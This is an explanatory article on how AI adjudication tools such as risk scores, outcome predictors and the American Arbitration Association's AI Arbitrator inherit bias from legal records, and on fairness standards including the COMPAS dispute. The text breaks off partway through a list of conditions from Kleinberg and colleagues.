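# Bias in AI adjudication tools: how it is inherited from legal data, tested for and reduced

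## What AI adjudication tools do and what they learn from

An AI adjudication tool is software that recommends, drafts or makes a decision on someone's legal claim, liability, sentence or entitlement. Courts, arbitration bodies and government agencies have adopted these tools mainly to process cases faster and at lower cost, and partly in the hope of more consistent decisions. Most of the tools learn from records of earlier decisions and from other text about law and people. If judges or officials treated one group worse than another in those decisions, a tool can learn the pattern and repeat it in later cases.

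### Four kinds of tool

Risk scores have the longest history of these tools. A risk score estimates how likely a person is to do something such as reoffend or miss a court date, and a judge sees the estimate before deciding on bail or a sentence. The best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial score that courts in several US states have used. British risk scores include the Offender Assessment System and the Offender Group Re-Conviction Scale, both listed in the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI Justice Atlas*.

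Outcome predictors estimate how a court or arbitrator would decide a dispute. The American Arbitration Association, a not-for-profit body that runs private dispute resolution, offers one called Resolution Simulator. It produces a simulated, non-binding outcome from a single party's submission, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). But a party who sees a forecast of defeat may settle for less or drop the claim, so a skewed forecast can do harm before any human decision-maker has looked at the case.

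Other tools draft the decision itself. They rely on large language models like those behind chatbots. These models learn to read and write from vast amounts of text. The same association's AI Arbitrator is the clearest example in regular operation, and the next part describes how it handles a case.

Agencies also use models to screen benefit claims. The UK Department for Work and Pensions has used a machine-learning model to flag possible fraud in requests for advances of Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. Staff then review the flagged requests. Even if such a model never refuses anyone, it determines who waits and who has to answer questions. Claimants may never learn that a model flagged their request, whereas a defendant's lawyer can often see the risk score.

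### The AI Arbitrator, step by step

Arbitration is a private alternative to court in which the parties agree to accept a neutral person's decision, called an "award". The American Arbitration Association opened its AI Arbitrator on 3 November 2025. According to the association's launch announcement, *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), the tool at first took only two-party construction disputes decided from documents alone, without a hearing. The association had trained it on its own construction awards and refined it with examples labelled by experts. Bloomberg Law's *American Arbitration Association Introduces AI Settlement Tool* (2025) put the number of awards at more than 1,500.

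The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page describes how a case proceeds:

1. Both parties agree to use the tool. If either declines, the case goes through ordinary arbitration.
2. Each party submits a position statement with its evidence and the legal authority it relies on.
3. The software summarises the claims, exhibits and law, and the parties confirm or correct the summaries.
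4. The software writes up the case as a whole, with the parties' positions, the key issues and a timeline. The parties can comment, and the arbitrator receives their comments.
5. The software summarises the key issues for the arbitrator, who can edit the summaries. It then generates an analysis of those issues, and the arbitrator gives feedback on that too.
6. The software drafts a proposed award. The human arbitrator reviews it, revises it where necessary and issues the final version.

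The parties never see the analysis from step 5 or the draft from step 6. A losing party can check whether the software summarized its claim correctly, but not how much of the reasoning came from the software or whether the arbitrator changed any of it. These two steps matter most for bias, because a summary can be accurate while the weighing of the issues favors one side. The arbitrator's signature protects the parties only to the extent that the arbitrator notices such bias and changes the draft.

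Quinn Emanuel reported that the tool had not yet issued an award as of March 2026, partly because both sides have to consent. The association has since extended it to commercial disputes, still only for two-party cases decided on documents. It expects to cover consumer and employment disputes eventually, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*. Bias would be a much more serious concern there, because construction and commercial cases are mostly between businesses, whereas consumers and employees are individuals whom discrimination law protects on grounds such as race, sex and age.

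The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator: Guardrails and Oversight*, which presents a video on oversight, describes evaluations meant to assess reliability and identify potential bias. The AI Arbitrator's main public page gives figures for time and money saved but none for how awards vary between kinds of party.

### How a model learns from past decisions

A simple outcome predictor learns from past cases, called its training data, which are arranged in a table with one row per case. Most columns hold inputs, the facts known before the decision, such as the sum in dispute, the type of contract and whether the claimant had a lawyer. One column holds the label, the recorded outcome that the model has to predict, such as "claim upheld".

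The model itself is a formula with adjustable numbers called weights. In logistic regression, a common and fairly simple formula, the computer multiplies each input by its weight and adds up the results, together with a constant, to get a total z. It then converts z into a probability p between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A total of 0.85, for instance, gives a probability of about 0.70 that the claim succeeds.

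To train the tool, the computer starts with arbitrary weights, predicts the outcome of every past case and measures how far the predictions are from the labels. If p is the predicted probability that a claim succeeds, the usual penalty is −ln(p) for a claim that succeeded and −ln(1 − p) for one that failed. A prediction of 0.70 therefore gives a penalty of about 0.36 if the original judge upheld the claim, and 1.20 if the judge rejected it. The computer adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the total penalty, and repeats the process until the total stops falling. For a new case, it applies the final weights to the inputs and outputs a probability. Someone still has to choose the cut-off (0.5, say) above which the tool recommends upholding the claim.

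Risk scores and benefit screens can work the same way with other labels, such as a new arrest within two years or an earlier finding of fraud.

This procedure takes no account of what the law required in those cases. The label records what somebody decided, so a model that perfectly predicts an unfair judge's decisions gets a perfect score. *Artificial intelligence & justice* (Holli Sargeant, 2026), an evidence review for the Nuffield Foundation, a British charitable trust, says that legal data "rarely contains ground truth", meaning an independent record of the right answer. The data also leave out every problem that never reached a lawyer or a court. Sargeant argues that the people whom the justice system serves worst probably appear least in its records.

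Developers first train a large language model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, using the same loop of prediction, penalty and adjustment but with far more weights. That text includes judgments and statutes, but also news reports, fiction and arguments on internet forums, so the model learns associations between names, dialects, jobs and conduct before it is used on any dispute.

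Developers can then adapt the model to legal work in several ways. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, specialised set of texts, such as past awards, and changes the model's weights. In retrieval-augmented generation, the software looks up relevant documents and supplies them to the model along with the case, without changing the weights. Developers can also write detailed instructions, known as prompts.

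These methods use past decisions in different ways, which affects how a bias can be traced to its source. A checker can list the inputs to a logistic regression and read their weights, but a language model's bias against one group might come from the general text, the fine-tuning cases, the retrieved documents or the wording of the prompt. The American Arbitration Association used the word "trained" in its launch announcement without specifying which method it meant. Its *Designing AI for Trust in Dispute Resolution* describes carefully engineered prompts, retrieval and models confined to defined sets of documents. If past awards reach the model mainly through retrieval, a checker should closely examine which awards the software selects for a given case, but if they changed the model's weights, the checker needs to consider the whole collection.

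### Three meanings of "bias"

People who argue about biased tools often mean different things by the word.

In statistics, bias is error that tends in one direction, so it does not cancel out over many cases. A model that overstates every claimant's chance of success by five percentage points is biased in this sense, even if it treats all groups alike.

In a second usage, "bias" means unequal outcomes, such as one group winning 60% of its claims and another 45%. The gap alone doesn't establish the cause. The groups may have brought different kinds of claims, had different access to lawyers, or been treated unfairly.

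Prejudice, the third meaning, concerns the reason for a decision. A prejudiced decision-maker treats someone worse because of who they are. Software has no such motives, but it can reproduce prejudiced decisions that people made.

The three can diverge, which causes much of the difficulty in the field. Suppose that past judges rejected valid claims from one group out of prejudice. A model that forecasts those rejections accurately reproduces the prejudice, yet it has no statistical bias when measured against its labels. It would therefore pass the standard check on a predictive model, which compares its predictions with recorded outcomes.

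Measuring a gap in a tool's performance between groups may not reveal its cause. Sargeant describes a 2021 study by Mistica and colleagues of Smart Assist, a tool that the Australian charity Justice Connect uses to route requests for free legal help to the right team. The researchers graded it with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of relevant requests the tool finds with the share of its picks that are correct. The tool scored 0.671 overall, 0.540 for older people and 0.638 for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander users. The type of legal problem did not explain the gap for older people, since it persisted in the categories where the tool did best. On family matters, the tool scored 0.545 for older people and 0.793 overall.

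Sargeant reads these figures as evidence of demographic bias. They show that the tool's accuracy was unequal, but not how many people ended up without help as a result or that anyone was prejudiced. The tool also did worst on legal categories with few past examples, so a lack of data can hurt performance without any ill will.

### How widely the tools are in use, and how little is public

Counts of adjudication tools are incomplete. Sargeant's mapping, published in July 2026, is among the more detailed but covers only the UK. It found 45 AI tools in or next to the justice system, of which 27 were live, 12 were pilots and 6 were exploratory. Few are adjudication tools in the strict sense. Most transcribe, schedule, search or summarise, and those open to the public tend to give information or help with documents. The review also largely excludes criminal justice, so it omits most risk scores.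 The closest tool to adjudication is perhaps a Home Office system, used across a national caseload, that summarises asylum cases for the officials who handle them.

Only 7 of the 45 tools had a public evaluation. One more was being trialled, with results due in spring 2027, and the other 37 had neither. Even among the 27 tools in daily use, 22 had no published evaluation. Government carried out three of the seven evaluations, all of its own tools, a vendor commissioned one, and academics carried out the other three. Sargeant notes that unpublished internal checks may exist. Still, the review found no UK study that measured how the effects of AI-assisted justice differ between groups, as a check for bias must.

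Basic facts about the tools are also missing. The developers of 26 tools did not disclose which model they used. For 18 tools it was unclear whether a person reviews the output, and 10 were recorded as having no such review. Where developers did name the type of model, it was nearly always a general-purpose commercial one. Outsiders cannot inspect the weights or training data of these models and can only test their behaviour. In the accompanying policy brief, Sargeant notes that the models change often, so a good result for one version does not carry over to the next.

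*Transparency, Governance and Regulation of Algorithmic Tools* (2022), a survey of UK criminal-justice tools, including those for risk prediction, found that information about the tools' purpose and use was hard to obtain and, when available, often too limited for a proper evaluation.

Besides formal tools, judges in England and Wales have had access to Microsoft's Copilot chatbot since April 2025. That September, a tax tribunal judge became the first there to confirm using it in a reported decision. The judge used it to summarise the parties' documents but made every evaluative judgment personally. The Scottish Courts and Tribunals Service stated in a 2025 policy, which Sargeant cites, that it was neither using AI for any form of judicial decision-making nor considering it.

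## Tracing prejudice in the legal record

A checker with access to a tool's training data can look for prejudice there before testing the tool. Biased judges are one possible source, but a record can also skew a model because police noticed some offences and missed others, because most disputes settled, or because the law that a judge correctly applied was itself prejudiced.

### The deposit claims

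Suppose tenants from two groups, A and B, bring claims against landlords who have kept their deposits. Each group brings 1,000 claims, of which 500 deserve to succeed. Past adjudicators upheld all the deserving claims from A but refused 30% of those from B. They refused every undeserving claim from both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Claims that deserve to succeed | 500 | 500 |
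| Deserving claims upheld | 500 | 350 |
| Deserving claims refused | 0 | 150 |
| Recorded success rate | 50% | 35% |

In a real audit, nobody would know how many claims deserved to succeed. The auditor would see only the claims, the decisions and the gap between 50% and 35%.

A model that matched every label would uphold 500 claims from A and 350 from B, and would score 100% for accuracy. A model that upheld every deserving claim would disagree with the labels in 150 of the 2,000 cases, so it would score 92.5%. A developer choosing by measured accuracy would pick the model that repeats the prejudice. This is label bias: error in the recorded outcomes that falls more heavily on one group than on another.

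Few models match every label, so suppose instead that a model can tell deserving claims from undeserving ones and knows each tenant's group, but has no information that separates B's 150 deserving claims that were refused from the 350 that were upheld. Training then pushes its forecast for a deserving claim to about 1.00 for A and 0.70 for B, the rates at which such claims were upheld in the data. The average forecasts for all claims are again 50% and 35%.

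The forecast's effect depends on how people use it. With a cut-off of 0.5, the tool would recommend upholding every deserving claim, and the gap would disappear. With a cut-off of 0.75, it would recommend refusing all 500 deserving claims from B. If tenants see the forecast itself, someone from B with a good claim to £1,000 might settle for £700.

### Prejudiced decisions

Federal sentencing in the United States is perhaps the best-documented real counterpart to the adjudicators in the example. The U.S. Sentencing Commission, which writes the federal sentencing guidelines, examined the sentences of 309,411 people in *Demographic Differences in Federal Sentencing* (2023). Federal courts had sentenced them in fiscal years 2017 to 2021. The Commission used regression, a statistical method, to compare demographic groups while holding other factors constant, including the type of offence, the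 guideline sentence and criminal history. Black men still received sentences 13.4% longer than those of white men.

Most of that gap came from the choice between prison and probation. Black men were 23.4% less likely than white men to get probation. Among men who went to prison, Black men's terms were only 4.7% longer than white men's, and among terms above five years, Black men's were about 1% shorter.

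The Commission's data record probation as a sentence of zero months, so the choice of which cases to include affects what a model would learn. Hispanic women's sentences were 27.8% longer than white women's when the Commission counted all cases, but their prison terms were 5.9% shorter. A model trained on all sentences could therefore learn to give Hispanic women longer sentences than white women, while one trained only on prison terms could learn to give them shorter ones. Anyone testing for bias should first find out exactly which outcome the label records.

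The figures don't prove that judges were prejudiced. The Commission names no cause, and it lacked data on charging and plea bargaining. But if prosecutors brought heavier charges against Black men for the same conduct, comparing people with the same charges would hide that prejudice.

*Federal Criminal Sentencing*, a RAND study, analysed more than half a million records from 2006 to 2020 and found that Black defendants' sentences were about 19 months longer on average. Demographic factors and elements of the sentencing guidelines accounted for nearly 17 of those months. This does not justify them, and the study treats them as evidence that the system's rules weigh more heavily on Black defendants.

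The same study found that significant differences remained in 14 court districts after it accounted for each district's population and use of the sentencing factors. A checker can look for this kind of pattern in any record that identifies the decision-maker. If similar cases show a gap in some offices but not in others, differences between the groups' cases are a less likely explanation for it.

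### Arrests in place of offences

Risk scores also have a problem with their labels. Nobody has a complete list of who committed an offence, so developers use arrests or police reports instead, and both depend partly on where the police look.

Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested the consequences using drug crime in Oakland, California. *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016) summarises their study for the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), the non-profit where Lum worked. They ran the police department's drug-crime records through PredPol, a program that predicts where crime will occur to guide police patrols. They then used public-health data and the census to estimate where drug users lived.

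Two areas with mostly low-income, non-white residents had about 200 times more recorded drug arrests than other areas, according to Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland*. Estimated drug use, however, was spread throughout the city. PredPol would still have sent officers almost exclusively to lower-income, minority neighbourhoods. According to Science News' *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias*, it would have targeted Black people at roughly twice the rate of white people, although estimated drug use was about equal in the two groups.

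This was a simulation that assumed people commit drug crimes where they live. HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* adds that the data were police crime reports and that the original article simplified its description of them. Drug crime is also close to a worst case for bias in police records, since there is often no victim to call the police. Burglary records probably follow the true pattern of crime more closely.

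For each type of record, an auditor can check whether a member of the public or an official started it. A finding of benefit fraud, for example, usually exists only because someone decided to investigate. When officials' searches produce most of the labels, the auditor needs an outside measure of the conduct, such as a survey, to compare with the recorded rate for each group.

### Disputes that leave no decision

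Most disputes never produce a decision for a model to learn from. *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Priest and Klein, 1984) explains why those that do are unusual.

Take a tenant and a landlord who dispute a sum D. The tenant thinks the claim has a chance p of success, the landlord thinks the chance is q, and a hearing would cost them c and k respectively. The tenant should accept any offer above pD − c, and the landlord should be willing to pay up to qD + k. They have no room to settle only if

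(p − q)D > c + k

If a tenant and a landlord dispute a £1,000 deposit and a decision would cost them £100 each, they would settle unless the tenant rated the tenant's chance of winning more than 20 percentage points higher than the landlord did. When the right answer is obvious to both sides, their estimates are close and they settle. The decided cases are therefore mostly those in which the parties disagreed about who was likely to win.

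Klerman and Lee, in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, conclude that this basic point holds under nearly all models of litigation and that empirical work largely confirms it. One such test, *The Selection Hypothesis and the Relationship between Trial and Plaintiff Victory*, found strong evidence for it across types of case and judges. Most other models and most of the data do not support Priest and Klein's better-known prediction that plaintiffs will tend to win about half of the cases that go to trial. A checker should therefore not treat 50% as the normal success rate and read departures from it as bias.

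Settlement can even reverse the apparent direction of a prejudice. Suppose we change the deposit example so that landlords paid 300 of A's deserving tenants before any hearing, because they expected to lose, but fought every claim from B, because adjudicators so often refused those. Adjudicators would then decide 700 claims from A and uphold 200 (29%), compared with 35% for B. A checker who looked only at decided cases might conclude that the system favoured B.

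Arbitration awards are often secret, so the training data may be incomplete or consist of whatever an institution chose to include (Gorer, 2026, *AI Arbitration*). The selection can be narrow even when the institution uses its own files. Two construction lawyers quoted in *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator* (Mealey's International Arbitration Report, 2026) say the AI Arbitrator was trained on about 1,400 documents-only matters from a two-year period.

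A checker should ask for the list of claims filed as well as the decisions, and compare how often each group's claims settled or lapsed. Knowing who chose the awards and what they left out also helps. Establishing that cases are missing is much easier than working out how they would have ended.

### Parties who arbitrate often

An outcome can also depend on who chose the decision-maker. In consumer arbitration, a company may have been through dozens of cases, while the consumer is usually in their first.

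Egan, Matvos and Seru (2025), in *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers*, studied about 5,000 disputes between US consumers and financial advisers from 1998 to 2019. The industry's regulator gives both sides the same randomly generated list of arbitrators, and each side strikes out a limited number of names. Industry-friendly arbitrators were 50% more likely to be chosen. If both sides knew the arbitrators equally well, their strikes would offset each other, and industry-friendly arbitrators would have no better chance of selection than consumer-friendly ones.

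An arbitrator who was one standard deviation more industry-friendly awarded consumers 14 percentage points less of the sum they claimed, or $33,600 less on the median claim of $240,000. A firm's advantage grew with its experience of arbitration and shrank when the consumer hired a lawyer who specialised in the field.

Egan and colleagues also used an economic model of the process to estimate that the average award would rise by $60,000 if neither side had a say in choosing the arbitrator. About 60% of that difference is due to firms' skill at striking out names. The other 40% arises because arbitrators are paid only when selected, which gives all of them a reason to favour the better-informed side. These estimates depend on the model's assumptions, whereas the 50% difference in selection comes directly from the data.

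A bias toward companies that all arbitrators share is harder for an audit to find, because comparing arbitrators can only show that some are friendlier to companies than others. An auditor can at least add the number of earlier cases each party had to the data and check whether awards fall as the company's experience rises. This bias works against newcomers of every race and sex, but it becomes a difference between protected groups if, say, members of one group are less able to afford a specialist lawyer.

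But arbitration records don't necessarily favour businesses. One lawyer in Mealey's International Arbitration Report wondered whether past awards in home-improvement disputes favour owners over contractors, given how widespread consumer-fraud claims are. If consumer law gives owners stronger claims, some of any such advantage would be justified.

### Prejudice in the law itself

Sometimes the decision-maker applied the law correctly, and the unfairness came from the law itself. Comparing the decision with the rules of its time will not reveal this.

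Damages for injury or death are a clear case, because US courts often estimate lost earnings from statistical tables that separate people by race and sex. In an example from PropertyCasualty360's *It's hard to have a discussion about this* (2022), the estimated lost earnings of a manager who has died are $2,069,865 if he was white and $1,666,297 if he was Black, because the tables assume a shorter life and fewer years of work for Black men. Critics object that the tables turn the effects of past discrimination into a reason for paying less now.

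A model trained on such awards would learn the discount even if no judge had departed from accepted practice. It might also keep applying the discount after the law changed. In 2019, California banned damages calculations based on race, ethnicity and gender (Mallery, 2023). A bill introduced in the US Senate in June 2025 would impose a similar rule on federal courts' estimates of future earnings, according to congress.wiki (2025), an unofficial guide to legislation. A checker should list the relevant legal changes with their dates and mark every training case that predates them.

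Simard's *Citing Slavery* documents how US judges still rely on cases about enslaved people as authority on contracts, property, evidence and many other subjects. In Michigan Public's *Slave cases are still cited as good law across the U.S* (2023), Simard estimates that there are about 11,000 such cases. From a sample, Simard also estimates that 18% of all published American cases either cite one of them or cite a case that does. About 80% of the time, judges do not mention the connection with slavery.

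It is less clear how much this affects outcomes. An 1848 dispute over a will that freed enslaved people produced a rule about delusions that courts now apply to anybody's will. Some scholars argue that only the rule matters, not the case it came from. Simard replies that citing these cases without comment does harm in itself and that judges should consider whether the cases deserve their authority. For an adjudication tool, the more immediate risk is perhaps that it retrieves such a case and quotes it to a party without any warning about its history.

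Since 2021 the Bluebook, the standard US guide to legal citation, has required a label such as "(enslaved party)" on citations of cases involving enslaved people. A checker can search for the label, but by mid-2023 only four judges had used it. Simard's team has built a database of nearly 9,000 cases, and matching the tool's sources against it would find far more than searching for the label.

### The language of judicial opinions

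Tools that work with text also learn from how judges write. Researchers have studied this with word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. Words used in similar contexts get similar lists.

To test for prejudice, the researcher takes a set of names and measures how similar each one is to words for success, such as "granted", and to words for failure, such as "denied". The difference between the two averages is the name's score, s. The researcher then compares the names of two groups:

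d = (average s for the first group − average s for the second) / standard deviation of s over all the names

The result lies between −2 and 2, and a value of about 0.5 in either direction counts as a medium effect.

*Gender and Racial Stereotype Detection in Legal Opinion Word Embeddings* (Matthews, Hudzina and Sepehr, 2022) measures how closely words are associated in embeddings trained on more than 12 million US legal opinions, the oldest from 1650. Male terms such as "he" and "man" were closer than female terms to words for success, with an effect size (d) of 0.46. The effect size was 0.60 when the test used the first names of male and female judges. African American and Hispanic surnames were closer than European surnames to words for denial.

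Dropping old cases is not enough to remove racial bias. Matthews and colleagues repeated their analysis with progressively later starting dates, and the racial associations for African American and Hispanic surnames remained moderate to large even when they used only opinions from 2000 to 2020. Jinturkar and colleagues (2023), in *Racial Bias Trends in the Text of US Legal Opinions*, likewise found that traditionally Black names were closer to unpleasant words in nearly all regions and periods between 1860 and 2009. The trend may differ for gender. *Sexism in the Judiciary* (2021) found that gender bias in case law declined as women entered the workforce.

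These associations are weaker evidence than they may seem. If courts denied one group's motions more often, that group's names would appear with the word "denied" more often, whether or not the denials were fair. The researchers also measured only the embeddings, not any tool's decisions. Modern language models represent each word according to its context, so the scores do not directly apply to them.

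Some evidence links judges' language to their conduct. Ash, Chen and Ornaghi (2024), in *Gender Attitudes in the Judiciary*, scored US appeal judges on how far their opinions associated men with careers and women with family, or used similar stereotypes. Judges with higher scores voted more conservatively in gender-related cases and were more likely to reverse a lower-court decision if a woman had made it. These courts assign cases almost at random, so differences in the kinds of case judges received are unlikely to explain the results.

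Anyone running such a test should use legal vocabulary. Matthews and colleagues found a large association in favour of Asian and Pacific Islander surnames when they used ordinary words like "pleasant", but a large one against those surnames when they used positive and negative terms drawn from legal writing.

### Why deleting the race or sex column fails

Other information often reveals a protected trait even after the trait itself is removed from the data to reduce bias. Permitted information that does so, such as a postcode, is called a proxy.

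Suppose the tenants in the deposit example live in two districts. The south has 900 of B's claimants and 100 of A's, and the north has the other 100 from B and 900 from A. In each district, half of each group's claims deserve to succeed. The adjudicators ignored district and refused 30% of B's deserving claims in both.

Now the developer deletes the group column. In the south, the adjudicators upheld 315 of the 450 deserving claims from B and all 50 from A, for a total of 365 out of 500, or 73%. In the north, the same calculation gives 485 out of 500, or 97%. A model given the district and the merits will forecast 0.73 for a deserving claim from the south and 0.97 for one from the north.

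The average forecast for deserving claims is now about 0.95 for group A and 0.75 for group B. The gap has shrunk from 30 percentage points to 19, so nearly two-thirds of it remains. Tenants from A who live in the south are also worse off than before, because the model treats them like their neighbours.

PredPol is a real example of this. The program used no race data, but it still picked out Black and Latino neighbourhoods in the Oakland simulation because it used locations. According to The Markup (2021), the company said that leaving out race data "eliminates the possibility for privacy or civil rights violations".

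Information about race is even harder to delete from text, because court opinions refer to people by surname throughout. Matthews and colleagues used US census data to compile lists of surnames that each indicate a person's race with a probability above 90%. A language model that reads the whole file may also pick up clues from a person's dialect, school or place of worship.

A checker can look for proxies by training a second model to guess each person's group from the remaining inputs. In the deposit example, guessing from district alone would be right 90% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This check requires knowing people's true groups, so it is better to keep the group column in a separate file for auditors than to destroy it.

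### When a tool's decisions become training data

Most developers retrain their models as new cases come in. If a tool influenced those cases, its earlier errors return as labels.

In the deposit example, suppose an agency adopts the model that matches the record. The next 2,000 claims are like the first, so the tool upholds 500 from A and 350 from B. A model retrained on all 4,000 cases learns the same 15-point gap. The gap is now harder to explain, because no human adjudicator refused the newer claims and comparing adjudicators can't explain those refusals.

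A gap can grow when decisions also determine what people find out. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) proves this for a simplified police force with one officer and two areas. It represents the force's records as an urn of balls in two colours, one for each area. Every day someone draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn.

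Suppose an officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to one area and 11% of visits to a second. A fair allocation would send the officer to the second area on about 52% of days. Ensign and colleagues showed that the second area's share instead approaches 100%. The more crimes an area has on record, the more often the officer is sent there and the more crimes are added to its record, so the small difference in rates compounds. Even if the two rates are equal, the long-run split depends on the initial records and on chance, and one can never tell from the records that the areas are the same.

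Information that arrives regardless of where the officer goes, such as crime reports from residents, slows this process considerably. In the researchers' formula, the second area ends up with about 54% of visits if these reports get the same weight as crimes the officer discovers, and 91% if they get only 1% of the weight.

A similar problem arises when staff investigate only the benefit claims that a screening tool flags, then add the fraud they find to its training data. Investigating a random sample of unflagged claims would help estimate how much fraud the tool misses. Reoffending data have a related gap, because courts can observe reoffending only among the people they release.

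To detect a feedback loop, a checker needs to know which past decisions a tool influenced and which version was in use. The checker can then compare the gap between groups across versions. Agencies should start recording this information before a tool goes live, since it may be impossible to reconstruct afterwards.

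## Choosing a standard of equal treatment

Before testing a tool, an auditor has to decide what counts as treating two groups equally. Several definitions are reasonable, and a tool that meets one will often fail another. Most also treat the recorded outcome as correct, which is a problem when prejudice influenced that outcome.

### The standards and their formulas

Let Y = 1 if a case had the outcome the tool is meant to predict, such as an upheld claim or a new arrest, and Y = 0 otherwise. Let D = 1 if the tool predicts that outcome, and let S be the score behind the prediction. Let G be the person's group. P(D = 1 | G = A) is the share of group A for whom the tool predicts the outcome.

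The simplest standard is equal rates of success, also known as statistical or demographic parity. The tool must uphold the same share of each group's claims:

P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B)

An auditor can check whether groups receive favourable decisions at equal rates without knowing which decisions were correct. This helps when the record is suspect. The four-fifths rule in US employment law compares rates of this kind. But if one group brings stronger claims than the other, equal rates would be unfair to that group. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, accepts the standard for hiring and admissions but finds it hard to justify for predictions of reoffending.

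Equal error rates, which computer scientists call equalized odds, compare people for whom the right answer was the same. The false positive rate (FPR) and the false negative rate (FNR) must both match across groups:

FPR = P(D = 1 | Y = 0)  and  FNR = P(D = 0 | Y = 1)

This standard suits adjudication because tenants with a good case should run the same risk of losing, whatever group they belong to. Who suffers from an error depends on the setting. A false positive from a risk score can lengthen a defendant's sentence, whereas a false positive in a deposit claim gives the tenant money that the landlord should have kept.

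Another family of standards requires a score to mean the same thing for everyone. Under calibration, people with the same score have the outcome equally often in both groups:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B) for every score s

Predictive parity applies the same idea to a yes-or-no prediction. It compares the positive predictive value, PPV = P(Y = 1 | D = 1), which is the share of the tool's positive predictions that come true.

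A judge who relies on a risk score needs it to be calibrated, so that the same score means the same chance of reoffending for every group. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) report that fewer than 50% of women with a score of 7 on COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, reoffended in Broward County, Florida, compared with more than 60% of men with the same score. A judge who assumed that a 7 meant the same risk for both would treat women too harshly. Wisconsin uses separate tools for men and women for this reason.

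Finally, a tool can be required to give like decisions for like cases. If x and x′ are two case files that differ only in the party's group, then

d(x) = d(x′)

where d is the tool's decision. This is probably the standard closest to how courts explain their own decisions, and paired tests check it directly. It is harder to apply to files that differ in other ways, since someone has to say which differences matter. It also misses proxies. The deposit model that used district instead of group would pass, because changing only a tenant's group would leave the forecast as it was, even though its forecasts still favoured A on average.

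### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation of COMPAS that started much of the modern debate about these standards. Its reporters obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County in 2013 and 2014 and searched public records for new arrests within two years. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the reporters counted 5 or more as "higher risk". ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives these counts:

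| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Not rearrested, rated low risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| Not rearrested, rated higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| Rearrested, rated low risk | 532 | 461 |
| Rearrested, rated higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

Among people with no new arrest, COMPAS had rated 805 of 1,795 Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 349 of 1,488 white defendants. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants.

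Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that error rates were the wrong measure. It found that, among people the tool had rated higher risk, similar shares of both races went on to reoffend, so a higher-risk rating meant roughly the same thing for each. Another team found that the scores were also calibrated, meaning that people with the same score reoffended at similar rates regardless of race.

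Both sides calculated correctly. ProPublica divided the 805 false positives by all the Black defendants who were not rearrested, while Northpointe's measure divides the 1,369 correct predictions by all the Black defendants rated higher risk. ProPublica had itself published the 63% and 59% that Northpointe's measure produces.

Some critics thought ProPublica's cut-off was too low, but Chouldechova also found large gaps in error rates at the higher cut-off they preferred. Differences in criminal history did not fully explain the gaps. After adjustment for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge, Black defendants with no new arrest still had 1.72 times the odds of a higher-risk rating compared with white defendants.

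*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had made an error in assembling its data, which raised the calculated two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error also distorted the positive predictive values, but it barely changed the false positive and false negative rates on which ProPublica had based its accusation.

### Why the error rates had to differ

Chouldechova showed that Northpointe's finding made ProPublica's almost inevitable. In a group of n people, a share p, called the base rate, have the outcome.

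1. The number of people with the outcome is pn. The tool correctly identifies pn(1 − FNR) of them.
2. A share PPV of the tool's positive predictions are correct, so for every correct one there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. The number of false positives is therefore pn(1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV.
3. The number of people without the outcome is (1 − p)n. Dividing the false positives by this number gives the false positive rate:

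FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates have to differ. Suppose that a tool for deposit claims has a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3 for both groups. With the recorded base rates of 50% and 35%, the formula gives

Group A: 0.50/0.50 × 0.3/0.7 × 0.7 = 0.30

Group B: 0.35/0.65 × 0.3/0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.16

In other words, the tool recommends upholding 150 of the 500 claims from A that adjudicators refused, and 105 of the 650 from B.

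The recorded base rates of reoffending in Broward County were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If COMPAS had had the same positive predictive value and false negative rate for both races, this difference alone would have made the false positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9, because Black defendants also had a lower false negative rate, which raised the ratio, and a slightly higher positive predictive value, which lowered it by a smaller amount.

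A developer can equalise the false positive rates only by giving up something else. If A's rate were lowered to 16% while the PPV stayed at 70%, the deposit tool would miss 62% of the claims from A that adjudicators upheld. If both error rates were instead 30% for both groups, the PPV for B would fall to 56%. Chouldechova thinks unequal PPVs may be the better compromise in some cases, since even a small difference in PPV gives developers much more freedom to bring the error rates together.

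### The matching result for scores

Working separately, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores, before anyone has set a cut-off. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group with a score of 0.7, 70% have the outcome, and likewise for every other score.
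- Balance for the positive class: people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
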